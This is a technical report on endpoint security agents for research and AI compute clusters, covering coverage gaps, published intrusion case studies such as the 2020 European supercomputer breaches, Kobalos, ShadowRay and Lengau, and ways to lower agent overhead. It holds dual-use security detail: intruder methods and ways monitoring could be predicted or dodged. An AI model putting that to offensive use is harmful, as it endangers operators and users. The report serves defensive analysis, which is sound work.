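Guo and colleagues warn that containers can hide software, and that some security auditing tools can't see inside them. The warning applies most clearly to tools that list the software installed on a node, since a container brings its own. It applies less to an agent with kernel hooks. All containers on a node share the host's kernel, so the hook still runs when a program in a container starts another one.

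The agent's record of programs in containers is hard to interpret because each program's path refers to the container's own files. Two programs with the same path on one node may be quite different, so the agent has to add the container's identity to tell them apart. The user's identity can also be unclear. The containers that companies use for web services, such as Docker's, assume that the person running them has administrator rights, according to Prout and colleagues. The Lincoln Laboratory cluster instead uses Apptainer, which does not need those rights and leaves the site's other access controls in force.

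If five members of a research group share one account, even the best agent cannot tell which of them did something. An inference service is an extreme case, because thousands of customers may send requests to one process running under one service account. Only the service's own log can connect a request to a customer.

Sites can avoid much of this. At Lincoln Laboratory, members of a project share files through an approved group while each keeps their own account. The scheduler also gives each compute node to only one user at a time. Any user process on the node should then belong to that user, which helps an investigator even if the agent has lost some events. It doesn't help when an intruder uses a stolen password, because the records identify the account's owner instead of the intruder.

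No published test seems to measure how often containers or shared accounts prevent investigators from identifying someone. The warning about containers comes from official guidance, and the concern about shared accounts follows from how accounts work.

### Firmware and management controllers

Most servers contain a baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that lets administrators switch the server on or reinstall its operating system remotely. Guo and colleagues note that its functions don't depend on the server's main processor, firmware or operating system. It works even when the server is shut down (CISA, 2023). An endpoint agent runs on the operating system, so it can't directly monitor what the controller does.

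The NSA and CISA jointly warned that attackers could use the controller's firmware to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools. Their guidance lists EDR among the tools that are ineffective against a compromised controller, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. This is an expert judgement from two agencies with good access to incidents, but they published no test with it.

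NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports that the company's security researchers found 18 vulnerabilities in one analysis of controller firmware and wrote nine working exploits. NVIDIA's own figures show that an attacker could take over such a controller, but they don't measure how often this has happened.

Restarting a diskless node removes most malware but leaves the firmware unchanged, so malicious code in the firmware could affect the next user. A stolen ordinary user account shouldn't be enough to alter the firmware, because users have no access to the management network and no administrator rights on the node. Firmware is therefore a bigger concern for operators who rent whole servers to customers with full administrator rights, and for those who expect attacks by states.

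The host agent also cannot monitor a DPU, a network card with its own processor and operating system. Chen and colleagues use a DPU because its position lets it inspect RDMA traffic. But their design assumes that the DPU is trustworthy, so an operator who relies on it must also protect the DPU in every server.

### Which sensor can record what

The table assumes a full agent that is keeping up with its events. GPU telemetry means routine readings such as load, memory use and power, and the storage log is the file servers' record of access. The last column gives the basis for the host-agent entry only. The entries for the other sensors describe what they could record if the operator turned on the relevant logging. The scheduler's log has no column, but it would add which account held the node at the time.

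| Activity | Host agent on the compute node | Login node | Network | GPU telemetry | Storage log | Basis for the host-agent entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Login to the cluster with a stolen password | No | Yes | Source address | No | No | Inferred |
| Program start inside a job | Yes | Only the command that submitted the job | No | Change in load, if it uses the GPU | No | Published tests of open-source collectors |
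| New code in a running Python process | Only its files and connections | No | Its outside connections | Change in load, if it uses the GPU | Its access to shared files | Inferred |
| Connection to an outside server | Yes | Only if traffic passes through it | Yes | No | No | Published tests of open-source collectors |
| Remote login from one node to another | Yes, on both nodes | No | Yes | No | No | Inferred |
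| Reading shared files | If file events are on | No | Volume of data | No | Yes | Vendors' manuals |
| RDMA transfer started by the host | Set-up at most | No | Volume; details with a DPU or special switch | No | No | Inferred, with official guidance |
| RDMA transfer started by the GPU | Set-up at most | No | Volume; details with a DPU or special switch | No | No | Inferred from a published test of a profiler |
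| Calculation on the GPU | Some driver calls | No | No | Load and power, but not the purpose | No | Inferred, with support from published research |
| Reading another user's leftover GPU data | No | No | No | No | No | Inferred from an operator's report |
| Identifying the person behind a shared account | No | Sometimes, from the source address | Sometimes, from the source address | No | No | Inferred |
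| Tampering with a management controller | Not reliably | No | Traffic on the management network | No | No | Official statement |

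## Case reports: intrusions on clusters and how they were found

Operators and security companies have published accounts of intrusions on clusters. The better accounts cover how the intruder got in, how long the intrusion lasted and how it was found. They almost never mention whether the compute nodes had a security agent, so whether one would have helped is a matter of judgement in every case.

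### Europe's supercomputers, 2020

On 11 May 2020, the team running ARCHER, a national supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, disabled all logins because of a "security exploitation" on its login nodes, according to SecurityWeek's *Cyberattack Hits ARCHER Supercomputer in UK* (2020). Jobs already running or queued continued. Within a week, the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre had detected malicious activity and suspended outside access, according to SoylentNews' *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers*. The same article says the attacks had also hit centres in Jülich, Munich and Dresden. bwHPC's *IT security incident* lists five more German systems as unavailable.

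The intruders logged in with stolen credentials for SSH, the standard program for working on a remote machine. Many researchers use a pair of SSH keys instead of a password. The public key sits on the cluster, and the private key should stay on the researcher's own computer, protected by a passphrase. In *An Attack on the Nation’s Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) describes the response he led at the University of Bath. He points out that users can leave the passphrase blank and that a cluster's administrators cannot check whether they have.

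At the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), Buchmüller (2020) reports in *Extending an Open-Source Federated Identity Management System for Enhanced HPC Security* that the intruders immediately used unprotected keys and may have cracked the passphrases protecting other keys. They then searched login records, SSH settings and command histories for more machines to enter. Researchers often have accounts at several centres, so one hijacked account could give the intruders access to another cluster.

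On most of the affected systems, the intruders installed a backdoor that gave an ordinary user administrator rights. Two files turned up repeatedly. One, called ".fonts", opened a command shell with those rights, and the other, ".low", removed the intruders' traces from log files.

Buchmüller dates the break-ins to between November 2019 and March 2020. The centres closed their systems in mid-May, so the intruders may have had access for six weeks to six months. The period was probably shorter at Bath, where Davenport's team treated 3 to 15 May as the period of the attack.

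#### How the warning spread

Bath learned of the attack from other people rather than from its own sensors. Jülich had warned the German office of Cray, the supercomputer manufacturer, and the warning passed through Cray's UK office to ARCHER. A message about ARCHER reached Bath's system administrator late on 11 May. By the following evening, the team knew that one affected account also had access to Bath's cluster, but the administrator saw no sign that anyone had gained administrator rights. He changed his mind the next afternoon, and the team took the cluster offline. The university's mail system had been marking emails about the incident as spam.

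That night, Bath received the names of the two files and their checksums, short codes calculated from a file's contents. The sender warned that the intruders might have compiled the programs separately on each machine, which would change the checksums. Davenport told his team not to bother with the checksums. The .fonts file had a setting that makes a program run with its owner's rights, whoever starts it, and there is no legitimate reason for a file of that name to have that setting.

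Cado Security's *Recent Attacks Against Supercomputers* (2020), from a company that was developing software for investigating intrusions, also found that nearly every victim had a different copy of the malware. A virus scanner that looked for exact copies of known files would have missed most of them. An EDR agent could have recorded an ordinary user's process creating the .fonts file and then opening a shell with administrator rights. The .low program could clean the logs on the machine, but not events that the agent had already sent to a central server. An intruder with administrator rights might have stopped the agent, but administrators can treat it as a warning when a login node suddenly stops sending events.

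The exploitation at ARCHER took place on the login nodes, so an agent meant to detect it would have belonged there. The case is weak evidence for putting one on compute nodes.

Patching might also have helped, but the accounts differ on this. Buchmüller reports that investigators found two of the programs the intruders used to gain administrator rights, and that both seemed to be adapted from public code for known flaws. Davenport thinks the flaw used at Bath was previously unknown, and writes that the wider community still doesn't know what it was. Bath updated its cluster only once a year, partly because emptying it of week-long jobs takes so long. Both accounts could be right, since Buchmüller also suspects that the intruders had a regularly updated collection of exploits.

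#### The argument about mining

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, reported that a group was attacking academic data centres to mine cryptocurrency. The team described two incidents that might or might not be connected. According to SecurityWeek, the intruders used some machines to mine Monero and others to relay traffic. EGI (2020) added on 20 May that it had no evidence of an intrusion at its own data centres.

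The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that the University of Edinburgh rejected cryptocurrency mining as the explanation for the ARCHER intrusion. In LRZ's *Supercomputers offline across Europe* (2020), the director of the Munich centre calls mining an unproven hypothesis. He says his staff would notice at once if power consumption jumped or large amounts of data left unannounced.

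Those are good ways to catch a miner or a bulk theft of data. An intruder who collects keys and moves on uses hardly any power and copies only a few kilobytes, so readings at LRZ could have stayed normal during months of unauthorised access. Process and file records are much better for detecting that kind of intrusion.

#### Recovery

Many of the centres were offline for much longer than the "hours and perhaps days" that Prout and colleagues give when citing these breaches as a reason to secure supercomputers. KIT's two systems returned in mid-June (KIT, 2020). The University of Duisburg-Essen's cluster resumed restricted operation only in September (University of Duisburg-Essen, *IT security*). LRZ planned to admit users only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. at first, so that staff could watch the system more closely.

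KIT reinstalled its systems, replaced every password, and added a second login factor. It also began running continuous checks with auditd and scanners for malware and files that run with their owner's rights. Auditd had the highest overhead of the collectors tested on single machines, so KIT evidently thought host records were worth some lost performance after the attack. Buchmüller doesn't say whether these checks run on compute nodes.

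### Kobalos

Kobalos, a backdoor less conspicuous than mining malware, was already on some clusters before the mining reports. It runs on Linux and similar systems, and the antivirus company ESET (2021) found it on supercomputers and other servers. Its first confirmed activity dates from late 2019, and the group behind it stayed active throughout 2020. Only tens of machines appear to have been infected worldwide, including one cluster machine with at least 512 GB of memory and almost a petabyte of storage.

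Nobody has established how the intruders got in. On most of the infected machines ESET investigated, the intruders had replaced the SSH client, which people use to log in to other machines, with a version that recorded usernames, passwords and destinations. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan (2021), in *A Wild Kobalos Appears*, suggest that Kobalos may have spread through these stolen passwords. They also consider it plausible that the intruders exploited a known software flaw, because some victims ran old or unpatched systems.

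Kobalos usually hid inside sshd, the program that accepts SSH logins. The altered sshd behaved normally until a connection arrived from a particular port on the intruder's machine, and then required a private key and a password. Kobalos needed no new open port, and its traffic was encrypted. The intruders also forged the dates of files they replaced, and investigators found no history of their commands.

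An infected server could respond differently to a connection from the special port, so ESET scanned the internet for servers that did so and notified their owners. The scan could find only machines that ESET could reach from outside, so it may well have missed infected compute nodes, which usually sit behind the login nodes.

A full agent could plausibly have recorded a shell that sshd started without a matching login record and, if file events were switched on, an unexpected program overwriting the SSH software. A malware scanner would have been less useful before ESET analysed Kobalos and added detection for it to its own products. One of the victims was an endpoint security company, so an agent might not have caught the malware, though the affected servers may not have run one.

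A sensor at the cluster's entrance could also detect Kobalos from its network traffic, without touching a compute node. Communication with Kobalos lacks the short readable banner that opens a normal SSH connection.

M.Léveillé and Sanmillan distinguish three campaigns against supercomputers between late 2019 and mid-2020. The first used Kobalos, and the second used different tools to mine cryptocurrency. The third was the most widespread, and investigators never learned the intruders' aim. Separate campaigns would explain why some centres rejected the mining explanation while EGI reported miners. The campaigns may still be connected, because they shared some IP addresses. M.Léveillé and Sanmillan also report that most of the supercomputing victims were poorly prepared for forensic work, particularly for tracing who had done what.

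### ShadowRay

The ShadowRay attackers targeted Ray, an open-source system that companies now use to spread Python programs, including AI training and inference, over many machines. Ray's interface for submitting jobs had no password by default, because its developer, Anyscale, expected customers to keep it inside a trusted network. Anyone who could reach the interface could run code on the cluster.

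Oligo, which sells software for monitoring running applications, reported in *ShadowRay* (2024) that attackers had been exploiting this weakness for about seven months, installing cryptocurrency miners and collecting passwords and access tokens. In November 2025, Oligo described a new campaign that used the same weakness. This time the malware spread from one Ray cluster to another, and it limited its processor use to about 60% to attract less attention.

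These attackers broke in by submitting a job, so they did not need a stolen password or a login node. An agent on the machines running the job could have recorded Ray's process starting the miner, and would probably have recognised a common miner. Oligo sells a competing kind of host monitoring and benefits from making that point. A firewall rule that closed the interface to the internet would have kept these attackers out with almost no loss of performance.

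### Lengau and Fugaku, 2026

Users, not a security product, noticed something wrong on Lengau, South Africa's main research supercomputer. They saw performance problems across the cluster on 25 May 2026, according to MyBroadband's *South Africa’s flagship supercomputer hacked* (2026). The operator, the Centre for High Performance Computing (CHPC), shut down the nodes, restored them all from clean images and let users back in. On 30 May another attack forced the CHPC to take the whole cluster offline.

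CHPC told users that the intruders had installed mining malware and had probably obtained usernames, passwords, private keys and stored data. The Citizen's *Cybersecurity breach forces SA’s supercomputer offline* (2026) reports that CHPC's parent organisation later announced it had no evidence of compromised research data. ITWeb's *Cause of breach on SA’s supercomputer revealed* quotes a written reply in which the science minister blamed vulnerabilities in the ageing system, parts of which vendors no longer fully support.

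Of these cases, the Lengau intrusion is the strongest evidence for running agents on a research cluster's compute nodes. A full agent might have recognised the miner before it slowed anyone's work. Even if the agent had missed it, the events it uploaded would have survived the re-imaging, and CHPC would have had five days to use them to trace the first attack. Re-imaging removes malware from the nodes, but it doesn't cancel stolen passwords and may not close the route the intruder used.

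The cluster had 1,368 CPU-only nodes and nine with GPUs. MyBroadband estimated that mining could earn about 51 rand a day on the GPU nodes and thousands of rand a day on the CPU-only nodes. Monero mining runs well on CPUs, so an operator who monitored only the GPUs could miss it even on a GPU server.

Such a miner might be found without an agent. The scheduler shows which nodes should be idle, so a busy node with no job is suspicious. The minister's reply lists better monitoring for abnormal workloads and suspicious logins among the remedies, but an ordinary-looking job run under a stolen account would be harder to detect from load alone.

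In the case of Fugaku, Japan's most powerful supercomputer, intruders gained access to the internal network between 10 and 13 November 2026 through a public web page that displayed the machine's operating status, according to Tom's Hardware's *Japan’s most powerful supercomputer may have been hacked*. The operator, Riken, noticed suspicious communications on 12 November. The next day somebody tried to use stolen credentials on Fugaku, and Riken took it offline, according to TechRadar's *Japanese supercomputer hit by suspected cyberattack*.

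Riken found malware on some servers and identified 4,222 Fugaku users whose information may have been exposed. Those servers also held credentials for computing services elsewhere, so Riken had to warn other operators, much as Jülich did in 2020. Riken noticed the intrusion within about two days, through communications and a login attempt. An agent on the web server might have caught it sooner, but agents on Fugaku's 158,976 compute nodes would probably have added little at that stage.

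### The cases compared

The last column is a judgement in every row. None of the operators or researchers attributes a breach to a missing agent.

| Case | Way in | Time before discovery | What gave it away | Agent on compute nodes | Would one there have helped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European centres, 2020 | Stolen SSH credentials | About six weeks to six months; about ten days at Bath | Warnings between centres; the Swiss centre detected malicious activity | Not reported | Some, but one on the login nodes would have helped more |
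| Kobalos | Unknown; perhaps stolen passwords | Unknown, possibly more than a year | ESET's scan of the internet | Not reported | Only if the intruders reached those nodes |
| ShadowRay, first campaign | Job interface open to the internet | About seven months | Oligo's research | Not reported | Yes, probably |
| Lengau | Weaknesses in an old system | Unknown | Slow performance | Not reported | Yes, probably |
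| Fugaku | Public status page | About two days | Suspicious communications | Not reported | Probably little |

### Is a guarded entrance enough?

The argument for putting agents only on login nodes relies on those nodes controlling access to the cluster. The 2020 intruders logged in through them with valid keys, so a list of permitted accounts would not have stopped them. Their most revealing activity then took place on the login nodes, which supports running a full agent there even at a site that exempts everything else.

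ShadowRay and Fugaku are a bigger problem for the argument because the attackers didn't use a login node. An operator could easily leave a status page or a job interface off a list of entrances, so an exemption that depends on a single guarded entrance should also require regular scans from outside.

Stolen keys remain a risk. In 2026, the Swiss university EPFL closed its clusters' login nodes as a precaution after researchers disclosed a Linux kernel flaw that gives any user administrator rights. It found no sign of an intrusion, but EPFL's *Security* reports 193 private SSH keys in users' home directories that could be used to log in to the clusters. EPFL disabled access with those keys. An intruder who used the flaw on one node might have been able to collect many of them from shared storage.

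A second login factor would probably have done more against the 2020 intruders than an endpoint agent on any node. ESET also recommends a second factor against Kobalos. Under KIT's new system, an ordinary SSH key works only for an hour after its owner has logged in with a second factor. KIT has to make exceptions for automated work, but each exempt key can run only one command, from one address or a small range, and expires after a month. These login controls would not stop an attacker who enters through a web page or an open job interface, or a legitimate user who attacks the cluster from inside a job.

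### The limits of incident reports

These cases can't show how often intruders break into clusters with and without agents. Nobody publishes a count of clusters in each group, and intrusions that nobody noticed are missing from both groups.

Noisy intrusions are probably overrepresented among reported cases. A miner slows other people's jobs and raises the electricity bill, while someone quietly copying files may go unnoticed. *China's supercomputing centre may have suffered major data breach* (Goel, 2026) relays a CNN report about an alleged theft of more than 10 petabytes from a centre in Tianjin over nearly six months. It came to light when an anonymous account posted samples. The claim is unconfirmed. If it is true, data left at an average of about 640 megabytes per second, which a network sensor should have been able to detect without any endpoint agent.

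Cases can also take years to become public, and any count made in the meantime would miss them. Cybernews' *Canadian hackers accused of hijacking university computers to mine cryptocurrency* covers a US indictment alleging intrusions at universities with supercomputers between 2016 and 2019. One of the two defendants first appeared in court in November 2026.

An operator's statement that there is "no evidence" that data left a cluster is reassuring only if the operator had records that would have shown it, and most of the supercomputing victims in the Kobalos investigation had poor records. Similarly, Davenport's team found no evidence that the intruders had installed a program to steal passwords at Bath, but he notes that it is hard to prove there was none, so everyone who had used the cluster during the attack had to change their password.

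After an incident on Singapore's ASPIRE 2A supercomputer in May 2026, a member of parliament asked whether the government would publish the full investigation report and whether any data had been taken. The minister, Tan, replied that the operators had promptly isolated the affected systems and begun an investigation. A full report would be most useful if it stated whether the compute nodes had a working agent and whether anyone looked at its records before the intrusion was discovered.

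## Configuration tests: lowering the cost of an agent that stays on the node

Operators who want records from their compute nodes can reduce an agent's overhead without removing it. They can change what the agent copies out of the kernel, which processor cores it uses, when it does its heavy work, and how many nodes run it. Most of these changes reduce coverage somewhat, and published tests cover only a few of them.

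| Method | What it saves | What it gives up | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering in the kernel | Copying and processing unwanted events | Events that no current rule covers | Vendors' tests |
| Skipping file reads | Most of the events from a data loader | Who read which file | Tests of single tools; otherwise reasoning |
| Reserving cores | Interruptions by the agent's background process | Processor cores, but no records | Supercomputer operators' experience |
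| Capping processor and memory use | Long bursts of work | Records, when the agent falls behind | Mostly reasoning |
| Aligning wake-ups | Delays at different moments on different nodes | No records, but the schedule is predictable | Theory |
| Scanning between jobs | File scans while a job runs | Anything that disappears before the job ends | Reasoning |
| Scanning one shared image | Repeated scans of identical files | Changes made after a node starts | Official guidance and reasoning |
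| Rotating sample of nodes | Overhead on the other nodes | All agent records from the other nodes | Probability |

### Filtering and batching in the kernel

Much of an agent's overhead arises after the hook has run, when the kernel passes the record to the collector. Sekar, Kimm and Aich measured this step for *eAudit*, their eBPF collector. On a 12-core machine, putting a record in the shared buffer took about 0.8 microseconds and waking the collector took another 2.9, so an agent that did both for every system call would add 3.7 microseconds to each. eAudit instead gathers 100 records on each core before it queues them, and wakes the collector for every eighth batch. That cuts the average time spent on queueing and waking to about 0.01 microseconds per call.

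Batching also prevents record loss. With 12 busy cores and no batching, eAudit lost up to 60% of its records in some tests, but it lost none with 18 or more records per batch. Smaller records also reduce overhead. eAudit's averaged 17 bytes, compared with 175 for Sysdig and 850 for auditd. When the researchers padded eAudit's records to Sysdig's size, its overhead on 12 cores rose about elevenfold.

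These techniques keep every event, so an operator should ask a vendor about batching before giving up any coverage. With batching, however, an intruder who gains administrator rights could erase records still waiting in memory. To limit this risk, eAudit sends program starts and other critical events immediately and by default holds no record for more than about 16 milliseconds.

Filtering goes further and discards events before the kernel copies them. *Scaling real-time file monitoring with eBPF*, by Ghigoff, Ribas and colleagues, describes how Datadog, a monitoring company, does this for its own file monitoring. According to a summary on sysdesign-wiki, the agent keeps two lists in the kernel. One holds values that a rule matches, such as the path of the password file. The other holds values that the agent has determined no rule can match, such as a temporary directory when every rule concerns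 system settings. The kernel stage discards about 94% of more than 10 billion events a minute, and a second filter in the collector reduces the remaining roughly 600 million to about a million.

A filter on a compute node has to be very simple. Jiang and colleagues tried a more elaborate method in the kernel that compares events to find redundant ones. It removed over 70% of them but could process only 2,000 events a second per core, while their test script easily produced 100,000. Programs stalled while they waited for the filter.

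How much coverage filtering loses depends on whether the rules keep the events that later investigations need. In May 2020, a filter that kept only events matching known threats might well have discarded the creation of the .fonts file, because few administrators had heard of it. Filtering is safest for events that would be useless even in hindsight, such as repeated reads of training images by the same process.

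### Recording program starts and connections, but not file reads

An operator can also switch off whole types of event. osquery, an open-source tool for inspecting computers, can record program starts and network connections in near real time, though its documentation warns of extra processor use and many more log entries. Recording only these two types is an attractive minimum for a training node, where most events come from the data loader.

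The best published figures for such a setting come from a vendor, Isovalent. In *Tetragon 1.0*, Graf reports tests of the company's open-source eBPF agent. Recording every program start slowed a Linux kernel build by 1.68%, or by 2.46% when the agent also wrote the events to disk. The build produced about 2,600 events a second, far more than a steady training loop would. In a separate test that opened connections as fast as possible, monitoring them for suspicious activity reduced the connection rate by 5.88%.

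Sekar and colleagues got very different results when they used Tetragon to record most of the system calls in their tests, including reads and writes. The agent used more than six times as much processor time as the programs it monitored, and it lost about 90% of the records on a file-heavy test. They doubt that Tetragon's designers intended it for this use. The same agent's overhead can evidently be low or very high depending on its settings, so an overhead figure for Tetragon means little without them.

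Leaving out reads doesn't help every server. An operator with servers of up to 128 processors wrote on Falco's GitHub page that program starts and file openings make up the vast majority of the relevant system calls on those machines. The operator wanted to filter these calls in the kernel and was willing to lose some information about which process started which. Falco lets operators change which system calls it traces.

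If the agent doesn't record file reads, an investigator can tell that a stolen account started a copying program and contacted another machine, but not which of the research group's files it read. Access logs on the storage servers, if they exist, can supply some of that information. A compromise is to keep file events for a few sensitive places, such as SSH keys and system programs, and drop them for datasets and checkpoints.

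### Reserving cores for system software

Reserving cores means keeping jobs off a few of a node's processor cores and running the agent's background process and other system software there. This method loses no records and has the longest history on supercomputers. On ASCI Q, leaving one of the four processors in each node free made a large program run faster.

LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland, reserves cores on its GPU nodes. Benchmarks before its pilot phase showed that jobs scaled badly when background processes took time from their cores. LUMI first reserved one of the 64 cores. That left one of the processor's eight chiplets with seven cores for jobs and the others with eight, which made it awkward to assign cores to GPUs evenly. It now reserves the first core of every chiplet, leaving 56. Jobs lose an eighth of the cores, but they lose no GPU time unless they need those cores to prepare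 data. LUMI's documentation has no figure for the speed gained.

The Slurm scheduler can reserve cores and memory on each node, according to SchedMD's *Core Specialization*. Slurm keeps jobs off the reserved cores and normally confines its own background service to them, but an administrator has to assign a security agent to them separately. On the Frontier supercomputer, for example, the default settings for a service called Copper put its process on cores 1 and 2 and the eight application processes elsewhere, according to ALCF's *Frontier Slurm Pinning*.

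Slurm can also let users change how many cores it withholds from their job. In SchedMD's example, a user on a 16-core node asks for one reserved core instead of two and gets the other for the job. An operator who relies on that core for security software should leave this option off.

Linux also has a boot setting that isolates cores more strictly. *VSync* (2021) describes how it stops the kernel from placing any process on the chosen cores unless someone explicitly assigns it there. The researchers isolated every core but the first to keep other processes from disturbing their benchmarks.

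The most extreme version runs the job on a second, much simpler kernel alongside Linux. *On the Applicability of PEBS based Online Memory Access Tracking* (2020) describes one called McKernel, developed at Riken. It handles a few performance-sensitive system calls itself and passes the rest to Linux. Such designs outperformed Linux on small scientific test programs on up to 2,048 nodes. An agent's hooks in Linux would presumably miss the calls that McKernel handles itself, a security drawback that ordinary core reservation doesn't have.

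None of these sources tested a security agent. Reserving cores should remove most interruptions from an agent's collector, scans and uploads. However, it doesn't affect the hooks, and the agent still shares memory and network capacity with the job.

### Capping the agent's processor and memory use

Falco advises security teams to limit the agent's resources through Linux's service manager or Kubernetes. A processor cap can help a synchronous job even when the agent does the same total work. Suppose each of 1,000 nodes runs a scan at a random moment every 100 seconds. Each scan needs one second of processor time and competes with the job for a core. Without a cap, one-second steps can take up to twice as long. Linux usually enforces a cap in periods of 100 milliseconds. With a 5% cap, the scan runs for 5 milliseconds in each period and takes 20 seconds to finish, so a node loses at most about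 50 milliseconds per step and the job slows by about 5%. A reserved core would avoid nearly all of this slowdown.

A cap can also slow programs that must wait for the scanner's permission to open a file, because it slows the scanner. Operators should therefore cap only work that no program waits for. A cap on the collector does not reduce the overhead of the hooks.

It is hard to predict how much coverage a capped agent will lose, because it loses records mainly when the node is busiest. When Jiang and colleagues overloaded Sysdig, larger buffers didn't prevent these losses, and increasing the buffer size from 8 to 768 megabytes per core made the test script generate events 35% more slowly. A memory cap is even riskier because Linux may kill an agent that exceeds it, leaving the node with no working agent until something restarts it.

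### Aligning wake-ups across nodes

If the agent's routine work runs at the same moment on every node, the delays overlap. In the earlier example of 10-millisecond pauses on 1,000 nodes, this cuts the loss from about 1% to 0.01%. Even if the nodes' clocks differ by up to 5 milliseconds, the pauses all fall within 15 milliseconds and the loss is at most about 0.015%.

Synchronising processes to speed up cluster applications is an old idea. *Idle Period Propagation in Message-Passing Applications* (2017) cites a 2004 *Linux Journal* article on it. Nobody seems to have published a test with a security agent, and many commercial agents may not let customers set the timers. Only scheduled work, such as scans and rule updates, can be aligned. If 10,000 nodes then each upload a megabyte at once, the central server has to accept 10 gigabytes in a burst, so operators may need to stagger the uploads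 on a separate network. A fixed schedule also lets an intruder predict the next scan.

### Scanning between jobs, and scanning one image

A scheduler can run one script on a node before a job starts and another after it ends. An operator could use the second script to scan temporary files, look for processes the user left behind and check system files for changes before releasing the node to the next user. The scan doesn't slow the job, but no other job can use the node until it finishes. A 30-second scan adds 0.07% to the node time of a 12-hour job and 10% to that of a five-minute job.

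This makes the method unsuitable for clusters with many short jobs. The Harvard cluster whose users submitted about 7.1 million jobs in 26 days has roughly 1,740 nodes. If every job had ended with a 30-second scan that held up a whole node, the scans would have used over 5% of the cluster's time. An operator could scan only after jobs above a certain length, or run one scan per node per day.

A scan after the job finds only what remains on the node, so it would miss a miner that deleted its files and couldn't reconstruct which program started which. On a week-long job, it may find malware a week after it started running. The scan also has to run before any script that cleans the node.

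The same scripts could switch the agent to a lighter mode while a job runs and back again afterwards. However, an intruder with a stolen account could get the lighter mode by submitting a job. If the script that restores the normal mode failed, the node would stay in the lighter mode until somebody noticed.

Scanning the shared image saves far more work. If a full scan takes ten minutes, scanning 1,000 identical nodes takes 167 node-hours, while scanning the image once takes ten minutes and uses no compute nodes. NIST's draft overlay accepts this approach for vulnerability scanning, and such a scan would also find malware in the image. Scanning the image can replace repeated file scans but not the agent's record of events.

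### Full agents on a rotating sample

An operator could also run the full agent on some of the nodes and change the selection regularly. Suppose m of N nodes have the agent at a given time, chosen at random, and an intruder is active on k nodes. Each of those nodes is outside the sample with probability 1 − m/N, so the chance that the sample misses all of them is about

(1 − m/N)^k

The exact probability is slightly lower, because the operator never picks the same node twice. For a cluster of 1,000 nodes, the chance that the intruder escapes the sample is:

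| Nodes with the agent | Intruder on 1 node | On 5 nodes | On 10 nodes | On 20 nodes | On 50 nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 100 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 200 | 80% | 33% | 11% | 1% | Under 0.01% |

A sample is therefore much more likely to catch miners that spread widely than someone who quietly uses one node. Rotating the sample helps if the intruder stays. With a fresh random sample of 100 nodes every day, an intruder on a single node has only about a 4% chance of avoiding the sample for 30 days. If the operator instead works through the cluster in groups of 100, every node runs the agent at least once in ten days.

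These figures assume that the agent always detects an intruder on a node it monitors. If it detects one only half the time, independently on each node, the chance of missing an intruder who is on ten nodes rises from 35% to 60% when the agent monitors a sample of 100 nodes. An intruder who can tell whether a node runs the agent might also wait for the agent to move to another node.

Running the agent on only some nodes reduces overhead less than it appears to on a cluster that runs large synchronous jobs. If 100 nodes of a 1,000-node job have the agent, the other 900 must wait for them, so the steady overhead of the hooks slows the whole job as much as if every node had the agent. For scattered 10-millisecond pauses, the loss in the earlier example is 0.6% with 100 affected nodes and 1% with 1,000, so covering a tenth of the nodes still causes more than half the loss.

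Choosing whole jobs at random and running the agent on all of their nodes would cause less overhead, because most jobs would run without the agent. But if the operator selects a tenth of the jobs, an intruder whose nodes all belong to one job has a 90% chance of escaping monitoring, however many nodes that job has. This option suits an operator who mainly wants to learn what normal jobs look like.

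### A fair trial on the operator's own cluster

Published results can't show which of these settings suits a particular cluster. Datadog, which sells an eBPF agent, cautions that claims of negligible overhead are too simple at scale, and that the overhead depends on how an agent uses eBPF and what it monitors. A useful trial would run the same job with and without the agent and compare how long the job's steps take, because the agent's share of processor time is a poor measure of how much it slows the job.

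The test job should be a real workload, such as a training run with the same model, data and number of steps each time. A second job that reads many small files would test the data loader. At least three configurations are needed: no agent, the full agent, and the reduced setting the operator hopes to use. Testing EDR without virus scanning as a fourth would show which part causes any slowdown. Microsoft advises checking that no other security product is running, because two can conflict. For the run without an agent, the agent's kernel hooks should also be removed, since stopping the background process might leave them in place.

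The order of the runs should be random because the first run may be slowed by loading data that is already in memory for later runs, and because processors change speed as they heat up. In *Analysis and Characterization of Performance Variability for OpenMP Runtime* (2023), changes in processor frequency alone made benchmark times vary noticeably. Running the configurations back to back on the same nodes keeps differences between nodes out of the comparison.

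How many runs are enough depends on how much the job varies by itself. If run times have a standard deviation of s, and the operator wants an 80% chance of detecting a slowdown of δ at the usual 5% significance level, each configuration needs roughly

16 × (s/δ)² runs

If run times naturally vary by 1%, detecting a 1% slowdown takes about 16 runs per configuration, and detecting a 0.1% slowdown takes about 1,600. Few operators could do that many runs, so a trial may only show that the overhead is below some limit.

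Each run should report the median and 99th-percentile step times and the total running time. If two steps in every 100 take two seconds instead of one, the median stays at one second, the 99th percentile doubles, and the whole job slows by 2%. A run should have perhaps 10,000 steps, so that the 99th percentile is based on 100 slow steps rather than a handful.

The trial should also run at more than one scale, for example on 8, 64 and 512 nodes. If the slowdown grows with the number of nodes, scattered interruptions are the likely cause, and aligned wake-ups or reserved cores should help. Some agents report which part of their own code is busy. Isovalent, for instance, lists how often each of its eBPF programs ran and what share of the system's time it took. These figures help find the cause of a slowdown, but the trial still has to measure step times.

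At the largest scale, 16 pairs of dedicated runs would cost over $700,000. Each pair of 10,000-step runs on 512 eight-GPU nodes, at one second per step, would use about 23,000 GPU-hours, or $45,000 at an assumed $2 per GPU-hour. A cheaper design is to switch the agent on and off at random, perhaps every half hour, during a long production job that would run anyway. The operator would discard data from the first few minutes after each switch, when the agent is starting up. This trial would cost little beyond the slowdown caused by the agent, but the job would run without the agent half the time.

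### Counting what reaches the central system

Sekar and colleagues consider overhead measurements meaningless when a collector drops a large share of its events. The operator should therefore generate harmless test events during the same runs and count how many arrive in the central system.

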